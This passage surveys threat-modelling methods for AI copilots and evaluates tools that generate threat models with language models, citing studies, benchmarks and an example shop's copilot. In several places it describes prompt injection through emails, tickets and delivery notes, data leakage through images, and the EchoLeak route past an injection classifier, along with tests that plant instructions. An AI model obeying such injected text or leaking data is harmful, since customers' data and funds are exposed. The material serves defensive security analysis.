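Data-flow diagrams are deliberately simple. Sion, Yskout and colleagues note in *Security Threat Modeling* that the diagrams have only five types of element, which makes them easy to adopt but also has significant drawbacks. Although the diagrams are common, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) wrote in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* that nobody had previously explored how the diagrams affect analysts' performance.

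In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries judged a list of real and fabricated threats. Some also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. These students considered the data-flow diagram more useful, but it had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats.

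That result concerns checking a list that someone else wrote. A diagram may still help people write the list, since it can show parts that are easy to forget, such as the shop's help desk. When the team later checks whether a threat is real, a sequence diagram or a clear written scenario may be enough.

### Three AI-aware methods on one system

STRIDE and the students' catalogue predate copilots, so methods designed for AI might find more threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real product from a small or medium-sized company. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces customised market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The company rents its language models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

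A literature search in June 2025 produced eight candidate methods, of which the researchers applied three:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and mitigations for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. Its software then helps find threats using ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

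Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues looked only at four AI-aided processes and the 11 data flows into and out of them. The processes handle PDFs, process validated emails, prepare customer records and write reports. The researchers then matched each method's threats to OWASP's 2025 Top 10.

| OWASP 2025 entry | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
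| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain | None | None | None |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| 5. Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| 6. Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| 7. System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
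| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | None | None | None |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn covered the same four of the nine entries that applied, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. Using all three methods together would still have covered only four. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, but its advantage over ADMIn was mainly that it found information disclosure in more places.

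These figures don't measure recall, because OWASP's list doesn't include every threat to this system, and a method can cover an entry while missing most of the ways it could happen. The zeros are more informative. All three methods missed excessive agency, which rose to third place in OWASP's 2026 edition. In a statement published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Two of the methods identified that an email could inject instructions into all four processes, but none checked whether those processes had more power than they needed.

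The missing supply-chain threats matter to any company that rents its model. According to SC Media, OWASP's supply-chain entry covers third-party models, training data and adapters (add-ons that modify a model) as well as ordinary software. None of the methods had a catalogue or diagram symbols for these dependencies.

All three also missed the threat of misinformation. If the model misreads a figure in a PDF, the error could appear in a report that a customer relies on. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to identify where a wrong output could end up and who is responsible for checking it.

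#### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the methods and their results. They rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including effort, clear mitigations and whether it revealed threats they would have missed. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, especially for finding AI-specific threats and for the effort of regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people's behaviour.

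The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings. One said about data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, the team wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to its ticketing system.

These ratings are weak evidence of how complete the methods are. The developers rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats, even though that framework missed prompt injection, which they named as one of the most valuable threats to identify. They also rated the effort the methods take without having applied any of them.

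The study has other limits. It covers one system, and the researchers had to decide which OWASP entry each threat matched. They left an entry blank when the match wasn't clear, which may have lowered the coverage. Restricting the analysis to the AI-aided processes may also have caused the study to miss threats elsewhere. For example, unsafe model output might cause damage in the dashboard that displays a report.

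### The work in one complete pass

STRIDE per element checks each element of a diagram against the threat types that fit it, and the work grows quickly. The email system's diagram produces 166 combinations of element and threat type, not counting repudiation for any logs.

| Element | Number | Threat types for each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Data stores | 7 | 3 | 21 |
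| Data flows | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| Outside parties | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | | 166 |

At five minutes each, the combinations would take almost 14 hours. The analysis would probably take longer, because one combination can contain several threats. For the publishing system, the catalogue listed up to 16 ways to disclose information and 20 ways to deny service. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive analysis of the average diagram in the first two years, which had only 14 elements, would have produced 214 threats. One analyst working at the students' pace would have needed up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.

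The email system has 46 elements, about as many as the third-year students' diagrams. The students' analysis took nearly 74 hours of work and missed more than two thirds of the threats. Professionals may be faster, but a small company would struggle to repeat even a much shorter analysis for every release. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat modelling methods, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses.

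Microsoft's documentation lets a team analyse similar elements once, a shortcut called reduction that the students relied on. A copilot's team has to use it carefully, because two flows that look alike can carry very different text. At the shop, for example, help articles and tickets both travel from the document store to the orchestrator, but strangers write the tickets.

### Why AI systems make this harder

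Even all 166 combinations don't cover every threat. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a case in which STRIDE worked well for individual components of a power-grid testbed, but warns that it can miss threats that arise only when components interact. Copilots create many such interactions because the model chooses which tools to use at runtime.

In ordinary software, a programmer usually writes down the order of the steps, so an analyst can read it. A copilot with five tools and up to four calls per request has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 possible sequences of calls. Each sequence could also carry different text from one tool to the next, and a supplier may add a tool after the analysis. Nobody can list every possibility beforehand. The team can avoid needing such a list by treating the model as an attacker and checking what all its tools could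 reach together, as nccdavid recommends.

The evidence behind an analysis can also go out of date while the diagram stays the same. Suppose the shop has tested 200 hostile tickets and none led to an unwanted refund request. The shop would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the standing instructions. If a developer adds "be generous with upset customers" to the instructions, the model might start accepting false claims that it used to reject.

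New content can have the same effect. If the shop adds customers' product reviews to its corpus, the document store and the orchestrator stay in the same place on the diagram, but anyone who can post a review can now put text into another customer's prompt. An earlier decision to remove that threat, on the grounds that "employees write every shared document", is no longer valid.

### Shorter reviews

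One way to save time is to begin with the most serious harms. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with STRIDE per element in the car industry. Seven participants, one of them a trainee, formed two teams and analysed a system that updates a vehicle's software through a mobile app. Each team had six hours, split between drawing a diagram of the system and analysing it.

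The team using STRIDE listed threats and then ranked them. The other team used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first mark the important assets on the diagram and decide what protection each one needs. They then look only for threats to the highest priorities, such as information disclosure when confidentiality matters most for an asset. They skip elements they assume existing controls already protect.

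The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team and discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity, or in how soon the teams found high-priority threats. So eSTRIDE focused the work on high-priority threats without making it faster. Only one team used each method, so the difference could also come from the people involved. Each team also estimated the priorities of its own threats, and analysts who have just spent hours on high-priority assets may rate their findings higher.

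For a copilot, the threats that a focused review drops could matter later. A review might dismiss a delivery note that customers can edit as unimportant, though an attacker could use it as the first step in stealing addresses. Skipping elements that seem protected is even riskier. An eSTRIDE team analysing Microsoft 365 Copilot before EchoLeak might have assumed that the injection classifier worked and left out the route that Aim Labs later found.

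Another shortcut is to match the diagram against known patterns. Scandariato and colleagues describe a method by Dhillon in which analysts label each element with details such as its programming language, then check a library of 35 patterns. For a process with a web interface, for example, they check whether attackers can run scripts in users' browsers. Dhillon reported from 30 industrial projects that this method finds threats as well as STRIDE does and takes less time, but gave only anecdotal evidence. The method also can't find threats that are missing from the library.

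### Updating the analysis when something changes

A team can also do one thorough analysis and then review only the changes. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), written by a security consultancy for its clients, recommends an update when a change adds any of the following:

- a component, such as a new service or an outside company's product
- a trust zone, meaning a group of components that anyone with access to one can also reach
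- a threat actor, such as a new user role
- a connection that crosses between trust zones

Someone then has to document the security effects before the change goes live. For each new connection, the team checks whether it breaks an earlier assumption, which controls protect it and what each actor can newly reach through it. While a system is still being developed, Trail of Bits suggests keeping the trust zones, the actors, the connections between zones and the security assumptions up to date. It doesn't expect clients to maintain every table from the original analysis.

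In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system and found that analysts used them mainly to exclude threats. Assumptions deserve the most care because when one stops being true, the threats it excluded may come back.

Trail of Bits wrote its triggers for software in general and gives no figures on what they miss. Some important changes to a copilot add nothing to the diagram, so the shop needs extra triggers.

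| Change at the shop | Trail of Bits' trigger | What the team should recheck |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the courier's tool server | New component | Tool descriptions, credentials and possible routes for stolen data |
| It gives warehouse staff access to the copilot | New actor | Which orders and tickets they can open |
| The supplier replaces the model | None | Injection tests, refund mistakes and any ratings based on them |
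| A developer rewrites the standing instructions | None | The same tests |
| Product reviews enter the corpus through the help desk | Easy to miss, because the connection already exists | Who can write text that reaches other customers' prompts |
| The help desk starts displaying images | Easy to miss, because the page already exists | Whether the model's text can make a browser contact an outside address |

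The shop can apply Trail of Bits' scheme to the model and its instructions by recording their versions as assumptions. With a note such as "tested with this model and these instructions", the team can see which results to question when either changes.

Small changes across several releases might still complete the lethal trifecta, even if each release had a reasonable review. An occasional full analysis by people who didn't write the updates could help the team spot the combination. If they find a threat the updates missed, the team can work out which change introduced it and add a trigger for changes of that kind.

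## Threat models generated by language models

A language model can read a description of the shop's copilot and list its threats within minutes, so even a small team could run a fresh analysis for every release. Judging the quality of the list is harder. Researchers have compared generated lists with experts' lists, asked reviewers for their opinion, and matched threats to known flaws in a program. A tool that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

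### From documents to a draft

Most tools read documents, source code or a diagram, extract the components and data flows, look up threats to them and draft controls. A person then reviews the result.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that generates threat models from source code. One agent reads the code and summarises the services, login methods and data flows. A second agent uses the summary to write threats, stating the attacker, action and resulting harm for each. Further agents build an attack tree for each threat. An embedding model then matches every step in the trees to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A last agent drafts controls for the matched techniques.

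Every stage relies on what the earlier ones produced, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

| Stage | Possible error | Effect on the shop's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the input | The design document is out of date | The tool analyses a copilot that can't pay refunds |
| Extract components and flows | The tool omits the help desk or invents a database | Nobody considers images in old conversations; the list includes attacks on a database the shop doesn't have |
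| Look up threats | The tool prefers familiar threats | "Prompt injection" appears, but delivery notes don't |
| Draft controls | The control is generic or fits a different threat | The tool recommends encryption against a hostile ticket |
| Human review | The reviewer accepts whatever sounds plausible | A false threat uses up the budget, and a missing one gets no control |

Omissions are harder to catch than invented threats. A reviewer who knows the shop will notice a threat to a database that doesn't exist, but nothing on the list will show that the help desk was left out.

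ThreatForest uses ordinary code to check the output of each stage. One check rejects threats that refer to components missing from the first agent's summary. Such references were still the most common defect found in the threats during evaluation. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the checks catch only structural errors, such as an empty field, and miss well-formed statements that are wrong. If the summary contains an invented component, the component check will accept every threat to it.

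A later stage can sometimes correct an earlier mistake. One test application is a chatbot that stores its conversations in a cloud database. The tool described an insider with permission to read them, and the embedding model wrongly matched this to "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code. The drafted control was still sensible because it gave each part of the program access only to the tables it needs. The agent that wrote the control also had access to the original summary and the attack tree.

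For the same chatbot, the tool also produced only nine attack trees for the 12 threats it listed, so at least three threats apparently had no tree.

ThreatForest pauses so that a person can correct the summary, answer questions about the system and review the threats. The first pause is probably the most valuable, because if someone adds the help desk then, every later stage can take it into account.

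Some commercial tools marketed as AI-driven use a language model mainly to draw the system and fixed rules to list the threats. The rules list the same threats for the same system every time, but they miss any threat that no rule covers.

### Agreement with a reference list

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 Amazon cloud designs, each with a threat model written by security engineers. The language models read the code that sets up each system. GPT-4.1 achieved the following recall when it also received three worked examples and a machine-readable diagram.

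| What GPT-4.1 had to match | Recall |
|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 categories | 90.0% |
| Amazon services named in the experts' model | 56.0% |
| ATT&CK techniques | 49.9% |
| Codes for specific types of software weakness | 39.1% |

The first figure is weak evidence of the model's ability, because STRIDE has only six categories and a program that listed all six for every design would score 100%. Recall fell as the required answer became more specific, and a team needs specific answers to place a control. If a model correctly reports "information disclosure" but names only half of the services involved, the team still has to find the rest.

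*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with threat lists by novices and experts. Both test systems involved biometric login. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts found. The choice of prompt affected the results about as much as the choice of model.

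Tools can also miss the consequences of a threat they have found. The 2025 paper *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* asked models to sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. The standards body for these networks says that eavesdropping on one internal connection can also lead to spoofing and tampering. In almost all cases, the models gave only information disclosure. Similarly, a tool might report that a thief could read login tokens in the shop's chat log, but not that the thief could then sign in as Ana. The team might then encrypt the log without making the tokens expire.

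*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on this sorting task in 52 configurations, again using 5G threats. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small for reliable threat modelling.

Reference lists of known threats have gaps. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models also found plausible threats missing from the reference list, which a strict comparison would count as errors. The models' lists still lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

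The choice of reference matters even more when researchers train a model on it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ThreatModeling-LLM*, created descriptions of 50 banking systems and used Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool to list the threats. People then added controls from NIST's catalogue. Better prompts and training on these examples raised a small Llama model's accuracy at choosing the control codes from 0.36 to 0.69. But a model trained this way learns to reproduce the Microsoft tool's lists of threats, including their omissions.

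Wu and colleagues also scored how closely the generated text resembled the reference text. That score rose only from 0.944 before training to 0.979 after. The untrained model got most of the codes wrong despite its high score, so similar wording is poor evidence of a correct answer.

### Approval by reviewers

*Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, a February 2024 workshop paper by Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, is an early example of reviewers approving a model's answers. Llama 2 answered 72 questions about 12 design documents, and over 75% of the answers met the human evaluators' expectations. Many of the questions asked about the design itself, such as which components it included. The result is mostly of historical interest, because the model is old and answering set questions is easier than finding threats that nobody has asked about.

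*Auspex* (2025), by Crossman, Plummer and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, describes a tool that turns an architecture diagram into a written description, then lists threats using prompts based on the bank's own threat-modelling practice. The researchers ran it with GPT-4-Turbo on eight real banking systems. For each system, a specialist who had already modelled it by hand reviewed the results.

The specialists judged 85 of the 246 threats to be false positives, which gives a precision of about 0.65. Six of the eight mostly found the threats realistic. The judgements weren't entirely consistent, since the specialists called 16 threats both realistic and false positives.

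The specialists could also correct the STRIDE labels, but seven of the eight changed none. Crossman and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels were good. But STRIDE's categories overlap, so complete agreement on more than 200 threats may also mean that some specialists didn't check the labels closely.

This evaluation can't show what Auspex missed. The researchers could have compared its output with the specialists' own threat models, but they decided that these were too inconsistent in format to serve as a reference.

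In Leo and colleagues' evaluation, three language models graded each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the grades. A score of 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, but matches to ATT&CK were graded only as right or wrong. Both versions of the tool in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same seven applications.

| Average result | ThreatForest's pipeline | One agent in a single conversation |
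|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Controls | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Running time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single agent produced better threats and controls than the pipeline for about a sixth of the cost. The pipeline produced far more attack steps, but there was no reference list to check them against, so nobody knows how many of the extra steps describe real dangers that the single agent missed.

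A panel of models may share blind spots with the model it grades. To check for this, an independent judge from another model family regraded 56 items. Its grades were within one grade of the panel's on 97.6% of judgements, but matched them exactly only about half the time. The scores are useful for comparing two versions of a tool, but are much weaker evidence that a particular threat is real.

### Matching threats to known flaws

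In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared Microsoft's rule-based tool with their own GPT-5-based tool, ThreMoLIA. They used two programs that contain deliberate flaws so that people can practise finding them. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws.

On AzureGoat, a cloud application, ThreMoLIA covered all seven known flaws and Microsoft's tool covered four. The second program, a banking application with an AI support assistant, had 63 known flaws.

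| Tool and input | Known flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA with the diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA with some project documentation | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA with further documentation | 52 |
| The last two ThreMoLIA lists combined | 58 |

Ten of the flaws involved the AI assistant. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. This is the most encouraging result for a team with a copilot. The misses also suggest that a model trained to imitate Microsoft's tool, like the one in ThreatModeling-LLM, would miss such threats too.

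The combined list also shows that agreement between two generated lists can be misleading. If it is a simple union, 48 flaws were on both lists. The method for estimating a total from two analysts' lists then gives 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5, so a team that had found 58 flaws would conclude that almost none were missing, when in fact five were. The two lists weren't independent, because they came from the same model.

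Known flaws are a firmer reference than an expert's opinion, but the scoring still required judgement. An expert decided whether each flaw matched a generated threat, and a vague threat such as "an attacker reads other customers' data" could match several flaws. The study also didn't penalise false positives. Adamov and colleagues treat unmatched threats as potentially valid, since there is no limit to the threats a system could face. That is reasonable, but it leaves the tool's precision unknown.

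GPT-5 may also have seen these public programs during training. The researchers renamed both to make them harder to recognise, though a model could still identify them from their design.

### Different lists for the same design

A team that runs a tool twice on the same design may get two different lists of threats. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described the results of STRIDE GPT, an open-source threat-modelling tool, as unstable. Evidence from related tasks suggests that the problem persists. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three attempts to find flaws in web software, although Gemini came close.

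*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers automated attack testing, reports that two customers got different numbers of findings from repeated scans of the same code. It explains this with a simple formula. Suppose a run involves *L* decisions that the model makes by random sampling, and each has at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way twice. Then

*chance that two runs make identical decisions ≤ k^L*

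If the model makes 100 decisions and has a 99% chance of repeating each one, two runs match at most 37% of the time. With 20 decisions, the limit rises to 82%. The most effective remedy is therefore to leave fewer decisions to the model. At the shop, ordinary software could read the components and flows from a machine-readable diagram, so every run would at least start from the same list.

Combining several runs can recover threats that one run misses, but it also produces more entries to review. Adamov and colleagues ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and used the aggregated results, so their figures don't show what a team would get from one run. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) ran STRIDE GPT once on each of five designs for payments by AI agents. A single run can't show whether the tool is unable to find a missing threat or just missed it that time.

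### Time saved and time spent reviewing

Auspex's creators say it produces a threat model in minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand. JPMorganChase has deployed a tool called the AI Threat Modeling Co-Pilot, which may be the same system, but its claim is more modest. *Revolutionizing Threat Modeling with AI* (JPMorganChase, 2025) says the tool has brought "20% efficiency" to the company's threat modelling and uncovers an average of nine additional threats per model.

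These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't explain how it measured them. If the 20% refers to working time, a five-day analysis now takes four days, which is a useful saving for a large bank but still far from minutes. One likely reason is that people still have to gather information, check the output and agree on what to do. The nine extra threats would also be more impressive if the company said how many led to a change in a system.

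Reviewing a generated threat model can easily take longer than generating it. ThreatForest drafts about 240 controls per application in nine minutes. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a full working day, and two minutes is hardly enough to decide whether a control fits. A shorter list with the most serious threats first may save more time than a faster tool.

### Who should write the first draft

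The Norwegian energy company Equinor tells its teams not to generate threat models with AI. In *AI-Assisted Threat Modeling*, Equinor argues that the value comes from a team thinking through its system together, and that AI lacks the context and "will confidently miss what matters". Its teams first hold a threat modelling session and store the resulting threat model beside the source code. They then use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to challenge the threat model and check whether later changes affect it.

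*AI-assisted threat modelling* (2025), by Paul Brabban of the consultancy Equal Experts, addresses the problem that security specialists can't attend every team's sessions, which leaves developers to start from scratch. Brabban instructs an ordinary chatbot to act as a coach that asks questions, suggests threats and writes up the answers. Brabban reports drafting a threat model this way in a couple of hours, sometimes alone before taking it to the team. A colleague, Chris Rutter, predicts "consistently valuable threat models at virtually unlimited scale".

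The two positions are closer than they first appear. Brabban's post, which doesn't represent the consultancy's official practice, recommends "coaching, not delegation" and leaves decisions about priorities to people. Equinor welcomes AI as a reviewer. They disagree about whether a model may write the first draft.

Equinor is right that generated lists leave out important threats, as Mollaeefar and colleagues' comparison with experts showed. But teams also miss threats. The student teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study found only about a third of them, so omissions are a better reason to combine the two sources than to exclude one.

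False threats are a reason not to rely on a model where expertise is scarce. The specialists who rejected a third of Auspex's threats knew both security and the systems being modelled. A team without that knowledge might accept many of the same threats and spend money addressing them. The tool reduces the need for experts to write lists, but someone still has to recognise the bad entries. The variation between runs also makes Rutter's use of "consistently" hard to defend.

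Much of this evidence is old for a fast-moving field. Auspex used GPT-4-Turbo, ACSE-Eval used models from 2024 and early 2025, and even the models used in ThreMoLIA (GPT-5) and ThreatForest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in 2025. Current models probably miss less and invent less. That would weaken Equinor's point about quality but not its main argument, that a team learns about its system by analysing it. None of these evaluations measured what a team learned, or whether people who began with a generated draft stopped looking for threats sooner.

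A sensible compromise is for the team to spend an hour writing its own list before opening the generated one. The team still does its own thinking, and the two lists are more independent than two lists generated by the same model. If nobody would otherwise analyse the system, Brabban's argument is stronger, because even a flawed draft gives developers something to question.

### Getting better results from a model

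A structured diagram helps a model identify which parts of a system are at risk. In ACSE-Eval, adding one without worked examples raised recall for Amazon services from 45.6% to 53.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 44.7% to 51.3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's recall for attack techniques fell slightly, from 44.3% to 42.8%. Extra material can also lower a small model's recall. When Munshi and colleagues added the diagram to worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku's recall for STRIDE categories dropped from 32.3% to 19.6%.

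Curated catalogues supply threats that a model might miss. ThreMoLIA retrieves entries from several, including ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications. These entries probably helped it find the AI assistant's flaws, but the researchers didn't test GPT-5 without the catalogues, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A catalogue can also make results worse if the tool matches entries badly. ThreatForest's embedding model chose the right ATT&CK techniques less than half as often as the single agent, which relied on its model's training. A capable model or a person should check each match, instead of the team accepting whichever entry has the most similar wording.

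The shop could make the review easier by having the tool cite the file, data flow or permission that makes each threat possible. A reviewer could then quickly reject a threat to an invented database, because it would have no valid source. A real file can still fail to support the claim, so someone has to read it. Citations also don't reveal threats the tool missed.

Testing confirms a threat more strongly than any reviewer's opinion. For each serious threat, the shop should write down what an attacker would do and what result would show that the attack worked, then try the attack on a copy of the system with fake customer data.

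| Generated threat | Test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer can see someone else's order | Sign in as Ana and request Ben's order number | The API returns Ben's order |
| A delivery note can control the copilot | Put an instruction in a note, then ask about that order many times | The copilot follows the instruction at least once |
| The chat page can leak data through images | Have the copilot output an image address on a test server | The server receives a request |

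A failed attack doesn't always disprove a threat. If the API rejects Ana's request for Ben's order because of an ownership check, the shop has good evidence that this attack is blocked. But a model that ignores 50 hostile delivery notes may still follow the next one, or one worded differently.

These tests can only check threats that are already on the list. To estimate what the tool misses, the shop could use Adamov and colleagues' method and plant flaws in a test copy. The team might give the copilot a shared account, let the help desk load outside images and remove the ownership check. It would update the diagram and documents to match, without labelling the changes as flaws, then run the tool several times. If no run lists the help desk's outside images, the team has found a gap to cover by hand.
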